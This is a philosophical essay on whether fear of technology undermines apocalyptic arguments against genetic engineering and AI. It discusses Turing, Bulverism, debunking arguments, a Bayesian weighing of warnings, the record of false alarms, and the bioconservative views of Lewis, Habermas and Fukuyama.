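# Technophobia as a motive in philosophical critiques of genetic engineering and AI

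## What does it mean to say that fear of technology drives an argument?

Technophobia is fear of technology, or aversion to it, out of proportion to the danger. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that genetic engineering or artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human species or ruin what is worth having in human life. Their opponents often respond with a charge of technophobia, which is the claim that people make these arguments, or continue to accept them, out of fear of technology, and that the arguments should count for less because of it.

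Alan Turing made an early, related charge, that fear leads people to deny that machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer answering typed questions could pass for a person. One objection he expected, which he named "heads in the sand", was roughly that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but that the thought affects most of those who consider the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily superior, since then they are in no danger of losing their commanding position. He suspected that the feeling was strong among intellectuals, who prize thinking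 more than others do. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing thought dread led people to believe that thinking machines were impossible, while people today use it to explain the belief that powerful AI is coming and may kill us. Both explanations are psychologically plausible, since a frightened person may refuse to look at a danger or may see it everywhere. But if fear can lead to either belief, knowing that someone is afraid does not tell us whether they are wrong, or in which direction.

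The motives of people who favour technology also come under suspicion. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing during the nuclear arms race, argued that his age suffered from "apocalypse blindness", an unquestioning faith in science and progress that keeps people from seeing the catastrophe around them. Western Sydney University's *Where have all the Luddites gone?* (2023), a review of Richard King's book *Here Be Monsters*, mentions the phrase. Technophilia, a liking for technology as such, may bias a judgement just as technophobia may.

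### Trait, mood and insult

Psychologists use "technophobia" for a measurable trait in a person. The research grew out of work on computer anxiety, as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fear-Specific Technophobia as a Mediator*, and many researchers now use the word for several distinct fears. Yang and colleagues take their list of fears from Sinkovics, Stöttinger and colleagues (2002), who in *Reluctance to Use Technology-Related Products* asked 1,503 people in seven countries about cash machines. They chose cash machines because in many countries few people outside offices used computers, so answers about computers might have reflected inexperience rather than phobia. Respondents rated statements such as "ATMs are intimidating" and "Machines should not handle people's money transactions". The answers fell into three groups, concerning personal failure, preference for a human over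 a machine, and convenience.

Sinkovics and colleagues distinguished dread of devices such as the cash machine from concern about genetic or nuclear engineering. They noted that "phobia" implies something irrational, whereas such concern may be a rational judgement. Even within technophobia as a trait, the line between rational and irrational fear is unclear. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe the fear of inconvenience as rational scepticism about whether a device is worth the effort of learning it.

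Khasawneh (2018), in *Technophobia*, complained that researchers had used the word interchangeably with computer phobia, which is only one instance of it, and proposed a broader scale. One of the scale's five dimensions, as listed in *Technophobia and Its Associated Factors Among Registered Nurses in China*, is "cybernetic revolt", the fear of machines turning on people. Anyone who has concluded, for whatever reason, that advanced AI might escape control will presumably score higher on that dimension. If a researcher used the scale to show that people who warn about AI are technophobic, the result would mostly reflect the inclusion of that dimension. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults and treated technophobia and fear of a cybernetic revolt as separate dimensions, which leaves open how the two are related.

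Unease about a technology and worry about its effects can be only weakly related when researchers measure them separately. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 162 pairs of Chinese twins aged 25 to 35. On a seven-point scale, the participants averaged 3.07 for personal unease around robots (a sample item is "Robots scare me") and 5.50 for worries about the effect of robots on society ("Robots may make us even lazier"). The correlation between the two was 0.16, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers repeatedly drew one twin from each pair, so that family resemblance could not inflate it. Anxiety about AI slipping out of human control also had a correlation of only 0.03 with personal unease. In this sample, then, people who were scared of robots were hardly more likely than others to fear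 losing control of AI. The sample is small and the questions did not concern human extinction, so I would not draw conclusions about philosophers from it.

Technophobia can also mean the cultural mood of a period or a public. *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* are the stock examples from fiction, and the atomic bomb did much to spread the mood after 1945. The podcast essay *Raging Against the Machine*, by Historical Blindness, follows similar worries from radio through television and video games to the internet. Such a mood may explain why a warning finds an audience, but it explains much less about how its author arrived at it, and academics may not share the public's mood. According to Western Sydney University's review, King thinks that intellectuals have almost stopped criticising technology as such, and that once-prominent critics like Lewis Mumford and Neil Postman now get hardly any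 attention.

"Technophobe" is also used as an insult, much like the older word "Luddite". The Luddites were English textile workers who raided workshops and mills and smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. They broke wide knitting frames that employers used for cheap, inferior goods in the Midlands, shearing frames that threatened the skilled men who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire, and steam-powered looms in the North West. Many of them worked with machinery for a living. They were fighting employers over pay, working conditions and the quality of the product, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called their machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent some 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812.

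Historical Blindness likewise holds that the Luddites neither feared nor misunderstood machines, and observes that their name has become an epithet for anyone with even slight doubts about a technology. An American think tank gave out a yearly Luddite Award, and the 2015 award went to people warning of an AI catastrophe. The original Luddites had particular complaints about particular machines, but people now remember them as opponents of machinery in general. Anyone who uses the label today should at least check that they are not making the same mistake about a critic with specific complaints.

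### What makes an argument apocalyptic

Most objections to a technology are modest, for example that image generators cost illustrators their income or that only the rich will be able to afford gene therapy. An apocalyptic argument, by contrast, holds that a technology may end the human species or irreversibly destroy what makes human life valuable.

That definition covers two different fears. One is of extinction or loss of control, where a laboratory engineers a virus that kills nearly everyone, or an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. Many who argue this way speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The other fear is that people survive, perhaps in better health than ever, but lose what was valuable about being human. King expresses this second fear in the passage that Western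 Sydney University quotes. He sees the danger in people coming to regard themselves and others as "machines to be rewired or recalibrated" to suit the dominant ideology, and not in the monster, the zombie plague or the rogue AI.

Fear can distort arguments about extinction and arguments about lost humanity in different ways. An argument about extinction rests mainly on predictions. Nearly everybody agrees that extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen, so fear would distort the argument by inflating a probability. An argument about lost humanity also needs an account of what is valuable in human life, so two people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose that our edited descendants live for two hundred years and never grieve for longer than a week. One observer might see a triumph over suffering,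 while another might see people who can no longer love anyone very deeply. More data on the safety of gene editing would not settle this disagreement, and if fear has distorted one of the two judgements, the error is about value rather than probability.

Much of the dispute over genetic engineering concerns genetic enhancement, which means changing or selecting genes to raise human capacities above the normal level rather than to treat disease. Bioconservatives hold that enhancing humans is wrong in itself and that the law should ban or tightly restrict it, while bioliberals hold that it is not wrong in itself and that the law should generally permit it. Neither label indicates how frightened a person is. A bioliberal may think a particular edit far too dangerous to try, and a bioconservative may object to enhancement while being quite calm about the medical risks. A bioconservative argument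 also need not rest on a predicted catastrophe, since one can think a practice wrong without expecting it to cause large-scale destruction.

Many bioconservatives appeal to human nature, which exposes them to a further difficulty that King sees in his own position. According to Western Sydney University's review, we can maintain that technology corrupts us only if we have a fairly fixed idea of who we would be without it, and academics have distrusted such ideas for nearly half a century. This is an objection to a premise and would apply equally to a critic of enhancement who had never felt any alarm, so it is a quite different reply from the charge of technophobia.

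### Three claims inside the charge

"He's just a technophobe" takes a second to say and makes at least three claims, each of which needs its own support.

Saying that fear drives an argument can mean that fear caused the person's belief. A critic might say of an opponent of gene editing, "She is against editing embryos because the thought of altered babies has always horrified her," or of somebody who warns about AI, "He expects machines to take over because robots have frightened him since childhood." These are biographical claims, and diaries, earlier writings or the person's attitude to other technologies could support or undermine them. Showing that the person is afraid would not be enough, because the belief may have caused the fear, as it does when a passenger works out that the ship is sinking. The critic has to show that without the fear, the person would not have reached the belief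 or would have dropped it by now.

Someone who makes this charge also claims that the stated reasons are rationalisations, meaning that the belief does not depend on them. They might say, "She talks about unintended mutations, but if scientists ruled those out tomorrow she would find another objection," or "He says that nobody knows how to give a machine safe goals, but he would oppose the machine even if somebody did." The person accused need not be lying, because people can be sincerely mistaken about why they believe something. Turing touched on the usual symptom when he guessed that believers in the heads-in-the-sand objection would probably not be interested in any criteria for deciding whether a machine thinks. If no possible result would change someone's mind, the belief probably does not depend on the stated reasons. But a bioconservative who drops a safety objection after good trial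 results and still opposes enhancement is not necessarily rationalising, if she said from the start that enhancement was also wrong in itself.

Fear can cause a belief without turning the reasons for it into rationalisations. Someone frightened by a film may read about machine learning for ten years and find arguments that support the belief on their own. People also rationalise without fear, out of loyalty, vanity or financial interest. A campaigner whose income depends on public alarm, for example, could have weak reasons and no fear.

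The final step is the discount, the claim that the argument deserves less weight. The critic concludes, "So the ethics committee can disregard her warning about embryo editing," or, "So legislators need not answer his argument that an advanced AI would resist being switched off." This conclusion doesn't follow from a person's biography alone. It also requires a premise about how a belief's origin affects its credibility. Philosophers debate that premise in discussions of the genetic fallacy (judging a claim solely by where it came from) and the debunking argument (which holds that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true). The twin study helps show why the premise needs care. Tan and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for 27 per cent of the variation in personal unease around robots, a figure they treat as exploratory,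 and 32 per cent of the variation in worries about society, which their questionnaire classes as rational. If having a cause other than evidence were enough to discredit an attitude, it would discredit the rational worries as well as the unease.

Turing made all three claims, although he rarely discounted an argument because of its motive. He diagnosed a motive when he said he thought the feeling behind the heads-in-the-sand objection also explained the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and that God has given souls only to humans. Yet he also answered the theological objection on its own terms, asking whether an omnipotent God was not free to give a soul to an elephant and arguing that the case of machines had the same form. He withheld refutation only where the argument had no premise besides dread. A warning about genetic engineering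 or AI that includes premises about how genes interact, or about how a machine would pursue its goal, gives critics something to refute, and a critic who followed Turing's practice would answer those premises as well as diagnose the fear.

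## Does a fearful motive make an argument worse?

The "genetic fallacy" is the mistake of judging a claim solely by its origin. Philosophers often credit the name to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. At about the same time, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated how someone arrives at a theory from whether there are good grounds for it. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, suggests a political reason for Reichenbach's distinction. He had lost his post in Berlin, and the Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

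In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named a common form of the fallacy "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how he came to be wrong. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis insists that the refutation has to come first. He compares this to checking a sum, which you can only do by working through the figures yourself. Once you have found the mistake, you can look for its psychological causes.

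Saying "You only think gene editing is dangerous because it frightens you" is Bulverism if the speaker hasn't shown what is wrong with the case against gene editing. Lewis also noticed that people apply this method only to their opponents. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that the Bulverist tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons, while we have reasons and not causes. Lewis thought every belief has causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause.

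His rule works well for arguments that readers can work through themselves, but often they can't. A legislator who hears a virologist say that a certain experiment could start a pandemic may be unable to check the claim, and has to decide how far to trust the virologist. It then seems reasonable to ask whether the virologist says this about every experiment.

### When the cause of a belief matters

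Philosophers have used debunking arguments against beliefs about morality, religion, colour and time, among the many subjects that Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists. Applied to a warning about technology, such an argument runs as follows:

1. Fear caused the author's belief that the technology is dangerous.
2. Fear would have caused this belief whether or not the danger was real.
3. So the belief loses the support that the author's judgement seemed to give it.

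The second premise distinguishes this from the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Kahane (2011) explains the difference with the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Her belief is unjustified because how the coin lands has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off-track". His other example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

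Kahane also shows how easily the debunking argument goes wrong. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject the views on that ground alone. The disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have produced the belief, and Marx may then have looked for good reasons, found them, and kept the belief because of them. Every belief has some irrelevant fact in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not discredit relativity. The debunking argument works only if the off-track cause excludes any influence that would have led the person towards the truth.

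If a film frightened someone into studying machine learning, that doesn't discredit what she learned, unless the fear also determined which results she accepted. Kahane distinguishes finding real reasons after the fact from mere rationalisation, in which an influence that doesn't track the truth shapes both the belief and its justification. If fear was only part of the influence on a belief, it would make sense to discount the belief only in part.

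The second premise also fails if the fear itself responds to danger. A climber may back away from a high ledge because her fear makes her believe it is dangerous. If the ledge had been two feet off the ground, she would not have been afraid, and fear would not have caused that belief. Whether dread of altering human beings could respond to danger in this way is a separate question.

### What does "whether or not the danger was real" require?

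On the strictest reading, the second premise is that the author would believe in the danger even if there were none. Epistemologists call a belief insensitive if the person would hold it even if it were false. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) examines arguments of this form, in which the debunker argues that a belief isn't knowledge because it is insensitive.

This standard rules out far too much. If you were a handless brain in a vat, fed illusions of an ordinary life, you would still believe that you weren't one, so that belief is insensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, you don't know that you are not a brain in a vat. It then seems to follow that you don't know that you have hands, because having hands rules out being a handless brain. Few people who complain of technophobia want to accept that conclusion. Srinivasan adds that philosophical views about sensitivity may depend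 on a person's upbringing, in which case the debunker's argument would undermine one of its own premises.

On a more modest reading, the objection is that fear is an unsafe way of forming beliefs, meaning that it could easily have led the author to a false one. In the 2019 paper, Srinivasan regards this as the debunker's best hope, but argues that the critic has to say which method the author used, and the two sides will describe it differently. She imagines someone dismissing her feminism as the product of a left-wing education. She would reply that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, and the critic would answer that this assumes feminism is true. The same dispute can arise over a warning about technology. The critic says the author believes whatever her dread suggests, and the author says she believes what the laboratory reports indicate. If the critic's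 only ground for his description is that her conclusion must be wrong, he has gone back to Bulverism.

Critics can settle the dispute without assuming the answer, for example by looking at what the author said about other technologies or how she treated reports that contradicted her. Kahane says that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should at least rule out that a similar influence shaped their own. For example, someone who dismisses warnings about life extension as the product of fear may favour life extension because he is afraid to die.

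A debunking argument can show that someone has no justification for believing that a technology is dangerous, but not that the technology is safe.

### Which premises does the charge affect?

Suppose an author argues for a ban on home gene-synthesis machines. She says that the genetic sequence of a lethal virus is already in a public database, and that a machine costing a few thousand dollars can produce it. Based on her years in the field, she thinks somebody will probably try this within a decade. She adds that no medical benefit could be worth the risk.

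Anybody can check the database, and a competent laboratory can test the machine, so the author's fear makes no difference to either claim. But her estimate that somebody will probably try is testimony. It rests on her experience and judgement, which the reader can't inspect, so the reader has to ask how reliable she is. If fear raises all her estimates, this one deserves less weight.

Her claim that no benefit could be worth the risk is a value judgement, and the charge can weaken this kind of claim more. Kahane points out that reasons eventually run out, especially in ethics, and that people then fall back on intuition. If a belief rests only on an intuition, debunking the intuition leaves the belief unsupported. Many arguments that enhancement would destroy something valuable in human life contain a premise of this kind, so they are more vulnerable to the charge than arguments about how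 a virus spreads. An author who supports the same premise with an independent principle is less vulnerable, provided she would accept the principle without the intuition.

Debunking an intuition about value commits the critic to a view about what value is. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that some facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are no such facts, it makes little sense to complain that an attitude fails to track them. Someone who thinks that values come from what people ultimately care about could still tell a bioconservative that she would drop her objection after calm reflection. But that is a prediction, and she may still object even then.

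The line between what readers can check and what they must take on trust isn't perfectly sharp. In practice, readers take a long proof on trust until someone competent has checked it. A frightened author can also mislead using only true premises, by leaving out the ones that point the other way. A reader who confirms that the sequence is public and that the machine works still has to trust that the author hasn't omitted something important, such as the fact that the manufacturers screen every order. Readers can guard against this by looking for missing premises.

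### How much should a frightened warning count?

An invented example shows how to weigh testimony from people with different temperaments. Imagine that 10 per cent of new technologies are seriously dangerous. A calm author warns about 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A fearful author warns about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 80 per cent of the safe ones. If each of them considers the same 1,000 technologies, the warnings come out like this:

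| | Calm author | Fearful author |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous technologies | 70 | 95 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe technologies | 90 | 720 |
| Total warnings | 160 | 815 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | about 44% | about 12% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The probability of danger given a warning is the probability of both danger and a warning, divided by the probability of a warning. For the calm author this is (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 0.07 / 0.16, which is about 0.44. For the fearful author it is 0.095 / 0.815, or about 0.12. The probability of danger before any warning was 0.10, so the calm author's warning more than quadruples it, while the fearful author's barely raises it.

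A fearful author's warning does not make a technology look safer. Suppose her fear had no connection with danger, so that she warned about 90 per cent of both dangerous and safe technologies. A technology with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before her warning would still have a 10 per cent chance after it. The chance could fall only if she warned about a larger share of safe technologies than of dangerous ones. People who allege technophobia sometimes conclude that there is nothing to worry about, but they would need evidence of safety to support that.

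The fearful author's silence is also better evidence of safety than the calm author's. She stays silent about 5 of the dangerous technologies and 180 of the safe ones, so a technology she doesn't warn about has a less than 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. For the calm author, the chance is between 3 and 4 per cent. It is mildly reassuring, then, if someone who worries about nearly everything isn't worried about a new vaccine.

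Now suppose that one of the authors publishes a laboratory test instead of an opinion. The test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 5 per cent of safe ones. A positive result raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent, whichever author ran the test, because anyone can repeat it. Similarly, a valid proof is equally strong whoever wrote it. Fear could still affect which results an author reports. If the fearful author ran the test ten times, with independent errors, and told us only that it came out positive at least once, the probability of danger would rise to only about 22 per cent. Readers can guard against this by asking for all ten results.

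The conclusion in the example depends entirely on the figure of 80 per cent, the rate at which the fearful author raises false alarms. In a real dispute we aren't given that rate, and a critic who wants to discount an argument because its author is afraid has to find evidence for the rate.

### Every new technology had its prophets of doom

The Dutch philosopher Bodelier, in *Never do anything for the first time*, claims that every new technology prompts predictions of doom. Socrates complained that writing would ruin the memory. In 1835, before the first train on the European continent left Brussels, the Belgian parliament heard that passengers would be unable to breathe, eggs would arrive as omelettes and frightened cows would give sour milk. People later warned that films would soften the brain and that listeners wearing a Walkman would walk under oncoming cars. Bodelier thinks an ancient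 fear of the apocalypse comes first and people then think of a cause for it. He places the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns about AI and biotechnology, in the same tradition, but says we should take Harari's warnings seriously.

The examples give some reason to distrust a warning that rests only on alarm. But if every technology attracts prophecies of doom, as Bodelier claims, then the dangerous ones attract them too, so a prophecy is not evidence for or against danger. The examples also come from many different people over some 2,400 years, so we can't use them to estimate how often any one author raises a false alarm. Most of them concern lesser harms, such as sour milk, rather than anything like human extinction.

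Some prophecies may have failed because people listened to them. Bodelier himself observes that people respond to problems, and mentions the privacy laws and encrypted services that followed complaints about Google and Facebook. If such measures work, the complaints will look exaggerated in twenty years.

One can just as easily list early warnings that were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on lead in petrol, and IISD (2013) mentions the mercury poisoning at Minamata among the report's other cases. An earlier volume, from 2001, contained 14 case studies. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that in some of them the authorities ignored even "loud and late" warnings. The agency's editors chose these cases to illustrate the harm done by inaction, and Bodelier chose his to illustrate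 needless alarm, so neither list shows what share of all warnings turned out to be true.

### How many alarms were false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to count precautions that had proved unnecessary. The editors of the first report had asked industry representatives for examples, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They then compared each case with the findings of scientific panels and agencies.

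Only 4 of the 88 cases met their definition of a false alarm. They found that the risk was real in 28, including acid rain and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. They judged the evidence still uncertain or disputed in 32, including genetically modified organisms. In 11 cases regulators had never acted on the alarm. In 7 the people dismissing the alarm had defined the risk too narrowly, and the other 6 were trade-offs between risks.

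These figures weaken the argument that "people panicked about that too", since the most common examples of panic often turn out to be real or unresolved dangers. But more than four of the 88 warnings may have been mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism isn't one of the four, even though large studies found no link, because no health agency restricted the vaccine. The study therefore measures how often regulation was mistaken, while a sceptic about a particular warning would want to know how often warnings are. Hansen and Tickner also admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they openly favour more precaution.

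Two of the four false alarms had nothing to do with fear of technology. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. Fear of the disease therefore led people to use a technology. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme over a suspected link to a rare neurological disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as in the year before.

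Food irradiation comes closer to what critics mean by technophobia. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after a review of studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. From the early 1980s, national and international committees concluded that such food was safe to eat, but many consumers were still reluctant to buy it. Hansen and Tickner consider the 1968 decision completely reasonable on the evidence of the time. So a warning can be false without coming from irrational fear, and the number of false warnings is at best a rough guide to the number of frightened people.

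### The record comes from survivors

Relying on history is also a problem when judging apocalyptic arguments, because if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it.

If a hundred planets each invent ten technologies, and each technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 35 planets will survive all ten. A historian on any of these planets could truthfully write that people predicted extinction ten times and were wrong ten times. Historians on a hundred planets with harmless technologies would write the same thing. Any historian would therefore find a clean record of survival, whether the risk had been large or nil. One might reply that survival is still some evidence that the risk was low, because safer technologies leave more historians alive. It is hard to say how much this evidence should count, but it surely counts for less than ten failed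 predictions about something like the weather, which we would be alive to see come true.

This doesn't make the risk high, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe still has to give evidence. Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so the records of poisonings, laboratory accidents, crashes and near misses are still usable. If someone claims that a technology could kill everyone by becoming steadily more destructive, we might expect some lesser accidents first, and their absence would be evidence against the claim. It would be much weaker evidence against a danger that appears only once the technology passes some threshold.

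Arguments about lost humanity have a milder version of the same problem. Bodelier says that writing did not end in the demise of memory. That may be true, but the people who judge this all learned to read as children, and few of them can recite an epic from memory. If a technology changes what people value, those who live after the change may be poor judges of what was lost, though they may also be right that nothing was.

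### What should we expect if fear drives an argument?

An author's own record is better evidence of her motives than the history of the railway. If technophobia drives her argument, four predictions should hold. A prediction that holds supports the charge only to the extent that it would probably fail for an author who wasn't technophobic.

An author who fears technology as such would presumably dislike several unrelated technologies, even those with a good safety record. An author who warns about engineered viruses but welcomes vaccines, nuclear power and self-driving cars does not fit that description. General opposition doesn't prove fear, however. Bodelier mentions anarcho-primitivists, who live without television or smartphones because they believe complex technology dominates people and serves an elite. Their theory may be wrong, but it would explain their general opposition as well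 as fear would. Checking for general opposition would also miss biases other than technophobia, such as a financial interest in one particular alarm.

If fear is behind a critic's opposition to gene editing, her conclusion should stay the same while her reasons change. She might first oppose it because it causes unintended mutations, then, once these are rare, because it will be too expensive for the poor, and then, once it is cheap, because parents will feel pressure to use it. She may honestly have had all three reasons from the beginning, but losing one of them ought to make her somewhat less confident. If she is exactly as sure as before each time, those reasons were probably not why she held the belief. Her opponents still have to answer the objection about pressure on parents, since a reason found late and for bad motives may still be a good one.

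A critic's argument should fail when someone reverses the proposed change. If she says that raising human intelligence would be harmful, we can ask whether she thinks lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be harmful too, she needs a reason to suppose that the present level is best. She may well have one, and even if she doesn't, the fault could be an attachment to the way things are, rather than a fear of technology.

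Finally, we would expect a critic driven by fear not to respond to evidence. The best test is to ask her in advance what result would lower her estimate of the danger, and then see whether she lowers it when that result arrives. It would be unfair to expect her estimate to change much when the evidence is weak, and evidence about events that have never happened is often weak. Hansen and Tickner's saccharin case is an example of a warning that was dropped in response to evidence. In 1977 the American authorities required a cancer warning on the sweetener because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the mechanism didn't apply to humans, and the authorities eventually dropped the requirement.

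## Which warnings about genetic engineering are called technophobic?

C. S. Lewis, who coined the term Bulverism, expected it to be used against him. Near the end of *The Abolition of Man*, his three lectures published in 1943, he wrote that he most feared the reply that he was "only one more" obscurantist, putting up a barrier that science could safely pass. Jürgen Habermas, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, who published books against genetic enhancement between 2001 and 2007, have met much the same reply. All four writers combine predictions, which they may have exaggerated out of fear, with moral claims that a calm person could accept or reject.

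### Lewis: one generation designs all the rest

Lewis's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity's power over nature is always a power that some people hold over others. (description)
2. Whoever shapes heredity has power over everyone born later. (description)
3. One day a single generation will be able to make its descendants whatever it pleases, by eugenics, conditioning before birth and a perfect applied psychology. (prediction)
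4. The few who hold this power will see moral values as things they manufacture, so no value can guide them. (prediction)
5. They will therefore act on their impulses. (prediction)
6. Rule over others is tyranny unless the same moral law binds rulers and ruled. (moral claim)
7. So the final conquest of human nature would subject all later people to the impulses of a few. (conclusion)

He illustrated the opening premise with the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. An airline can refuse to carry you, the wireless makes you a target for propaganda, and people who use contraception decide who will be born after them. A reader with no fear of technology could accept all this and premise 6. The disaster comes from premises 3 to 5.

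Premise 4 is the easiest to attack. Lewis assumes that people who know how conscience arises, and can produce it at will, can no longer be guided by it. But a mother may understand exactly how evolution made her love her children and still think their welfare matters. Lewis replies that the designers must decide whether later people should have a sense of duty at all, and they can't appeal to duty to settle that: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Yet they could judge one value by others, which Lewis approves of in the same lectures when he says that a legitimate reformer shows that a precept conflicts with a more fundamental one. Designers reasoning this way could remove an inherited disease out of ordinary benevolence, and the catastrophe follows only if they give up every value at once.

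Lewis denied that his case rested on dread. He compared the shock of seeing people treated as raw material to a student's first day in the dissecting room, which is painful until one gets used to it, and called such shock "at most a warning and a symptom". He also anticipated the argument from earlier false alarms, with a joke about an Irishman who finds that a certain stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two of them will heat his house for nothing. Lewis meant that a series of harmless steps does not prove the last step harmless. He was right, but premises 3 to 5 still need their own support, because his point doesn't show that the last step is harmful.

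The novelist Ayn Rand paid less attention to Lewis's premises. In marginal notes that Lewisiana reproduces, she called him a "monster" who thinks that giving people new knowledge means gaining power over them. But the passage she was annotating is about people not yet born, who would have a decision made for them rather than be given knowledge.

### Habermas: who is the author of a designed life?

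Habermas, a German philosopher of the left who died in March 2026, published *The Future of Human Nature* in German in 2001. His main argument concerns the relation between the person who designs and the person designed:

1. To lead a life of her own, a person must be able to see herself as its sole author. (moral claim)
2. People are moral equals only if none of them has fixed another's make-up in a way that the other can never answer or reverse. (moral claim)
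3. Children can criticise and throw off much of what their parents taught them, but they can't argue with a genome that their parents chose. (description)
4. A person who learns that her parents chose her traits may be unable to see herself as sole author of her life or as her designers' equal. (prediction)
5. So parents should not design their children, except to prevent extreme harms that the child would surely have wanted to avoid. (conclusion)

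Habermas thinks that editing a child's genome for a purpose her parents chose could alienate her from her own abilities. If a couple who want a mathematician hire tutors, their daughter can quarrel with them at fifteen and take up dancing. She can still do so if they also edited her genome, but her body will keep the changes they made to turn her into a mathematician.

Liberal critics reply that nobody chooses her own genes. If two girls had identical genomes, one by chance and one by design, they would have the same talents and options, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be the author of her life. Elizabeth Fenton, in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature* (2006), also objected that Habermas makes autonomy and equality depend on a contestable picture of human nature. Habermas can answer that only the designed girl has to live with people who decided her talents for her and whom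 she can hold responsible.

Jonathan Pugh, who is sympathetic to the liberal side, argued in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) that many of these objections don't address Habermas's arguments. He finds two, one about interference with a person's freedom and one about natality, Hannah Arendt's word for the human capacity to begin something new. Pugh thinks supporters of enhancement can answer both, but not simply by pointing out that genes don't determine a person's life.

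Premises 1 to 3 do not depend on anyone being afraid. Premise 4 is a guess about psychology that nobody can yet test. The only people known to have grown from edited embryos are three children whose genomes the Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered in 2018 to try to make them resistant to HIV, and they are still too young to tell us much about authorship. If such children came to regard an edit much as other people regard an inherited trait, Habermas's argument would be much weaker.

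Habermas considered the suspicion that he was expressing anti-modern feeling. He granted that philosophers now seem to want to declare the human body taboo, giving it back some of the magic that science has taken out of the natural world. If that were all, he wrote, the right response would be to enlighten people about their archaic emotions. He replied that he wanted to protect the modern idea that people are free, equal and responsible for their own lives. He thought a society that limits a technology for this reason is applying modern principles to itself. This reply meets the charge only if premise 4 is plausible, because otherwise those principles are not in danger.

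In *What is Bioconservatism?*, Suuronen (2024) groups Habermas with Arendt as a defender of human openness and the conditions of ethical life, and contrasts both with Fukuyama, who defends human nature in a more traditional way. Arendt proposed to reconsider the human condition in the light of "our newest experiences and our most recent fears", which at the time included nuclear weapons. Her fears therefore led her to the subject, whether or not they shaped her conclusions. As Suuronen reads her, she did not imagine an earlier age without technology, and she also saw good in automation.

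### Fukuyama: what makes people equal?

Fukuyama, an American political scientist, made his case in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002):

1. People deserve equal respect because they share some essential human quality, "Factor X", that remains when we set aside everything accidental about them. (moral claim)
2. Factor X is not one ability. It is the way reason, language, moral choice and emotion combine in our species, and it depends on our genes. (description)
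3. Biotechnology will allow some people to alter that combination. (prediction)
4. Altered and unaltered people will then stop treating one another as equals. (prediction)
5. So states should regulate biotechnology, and allow treatment more readily than enhancement. (conclusion)

Critics can present Fukuyama with a dilemma over premise 2. If Factor X requires the full combination, some people with severe brain damage lack it, and he doesn't want to deny them respect. If it requires less, someone with a better memory and a longer life presumably still has it. Terrance McConnell, in *Genetic Enhancement, Human Nature, and Rights* (2010), concluded that no plausible account of human nature can support a prohibition on enhancement. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that moral status may work like a threshold. On this view, everyone who can reason about how to act is above the threshold, and being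 far above it gives a person no extra rights, just as a brilliant voter gets one vote like everyone else.

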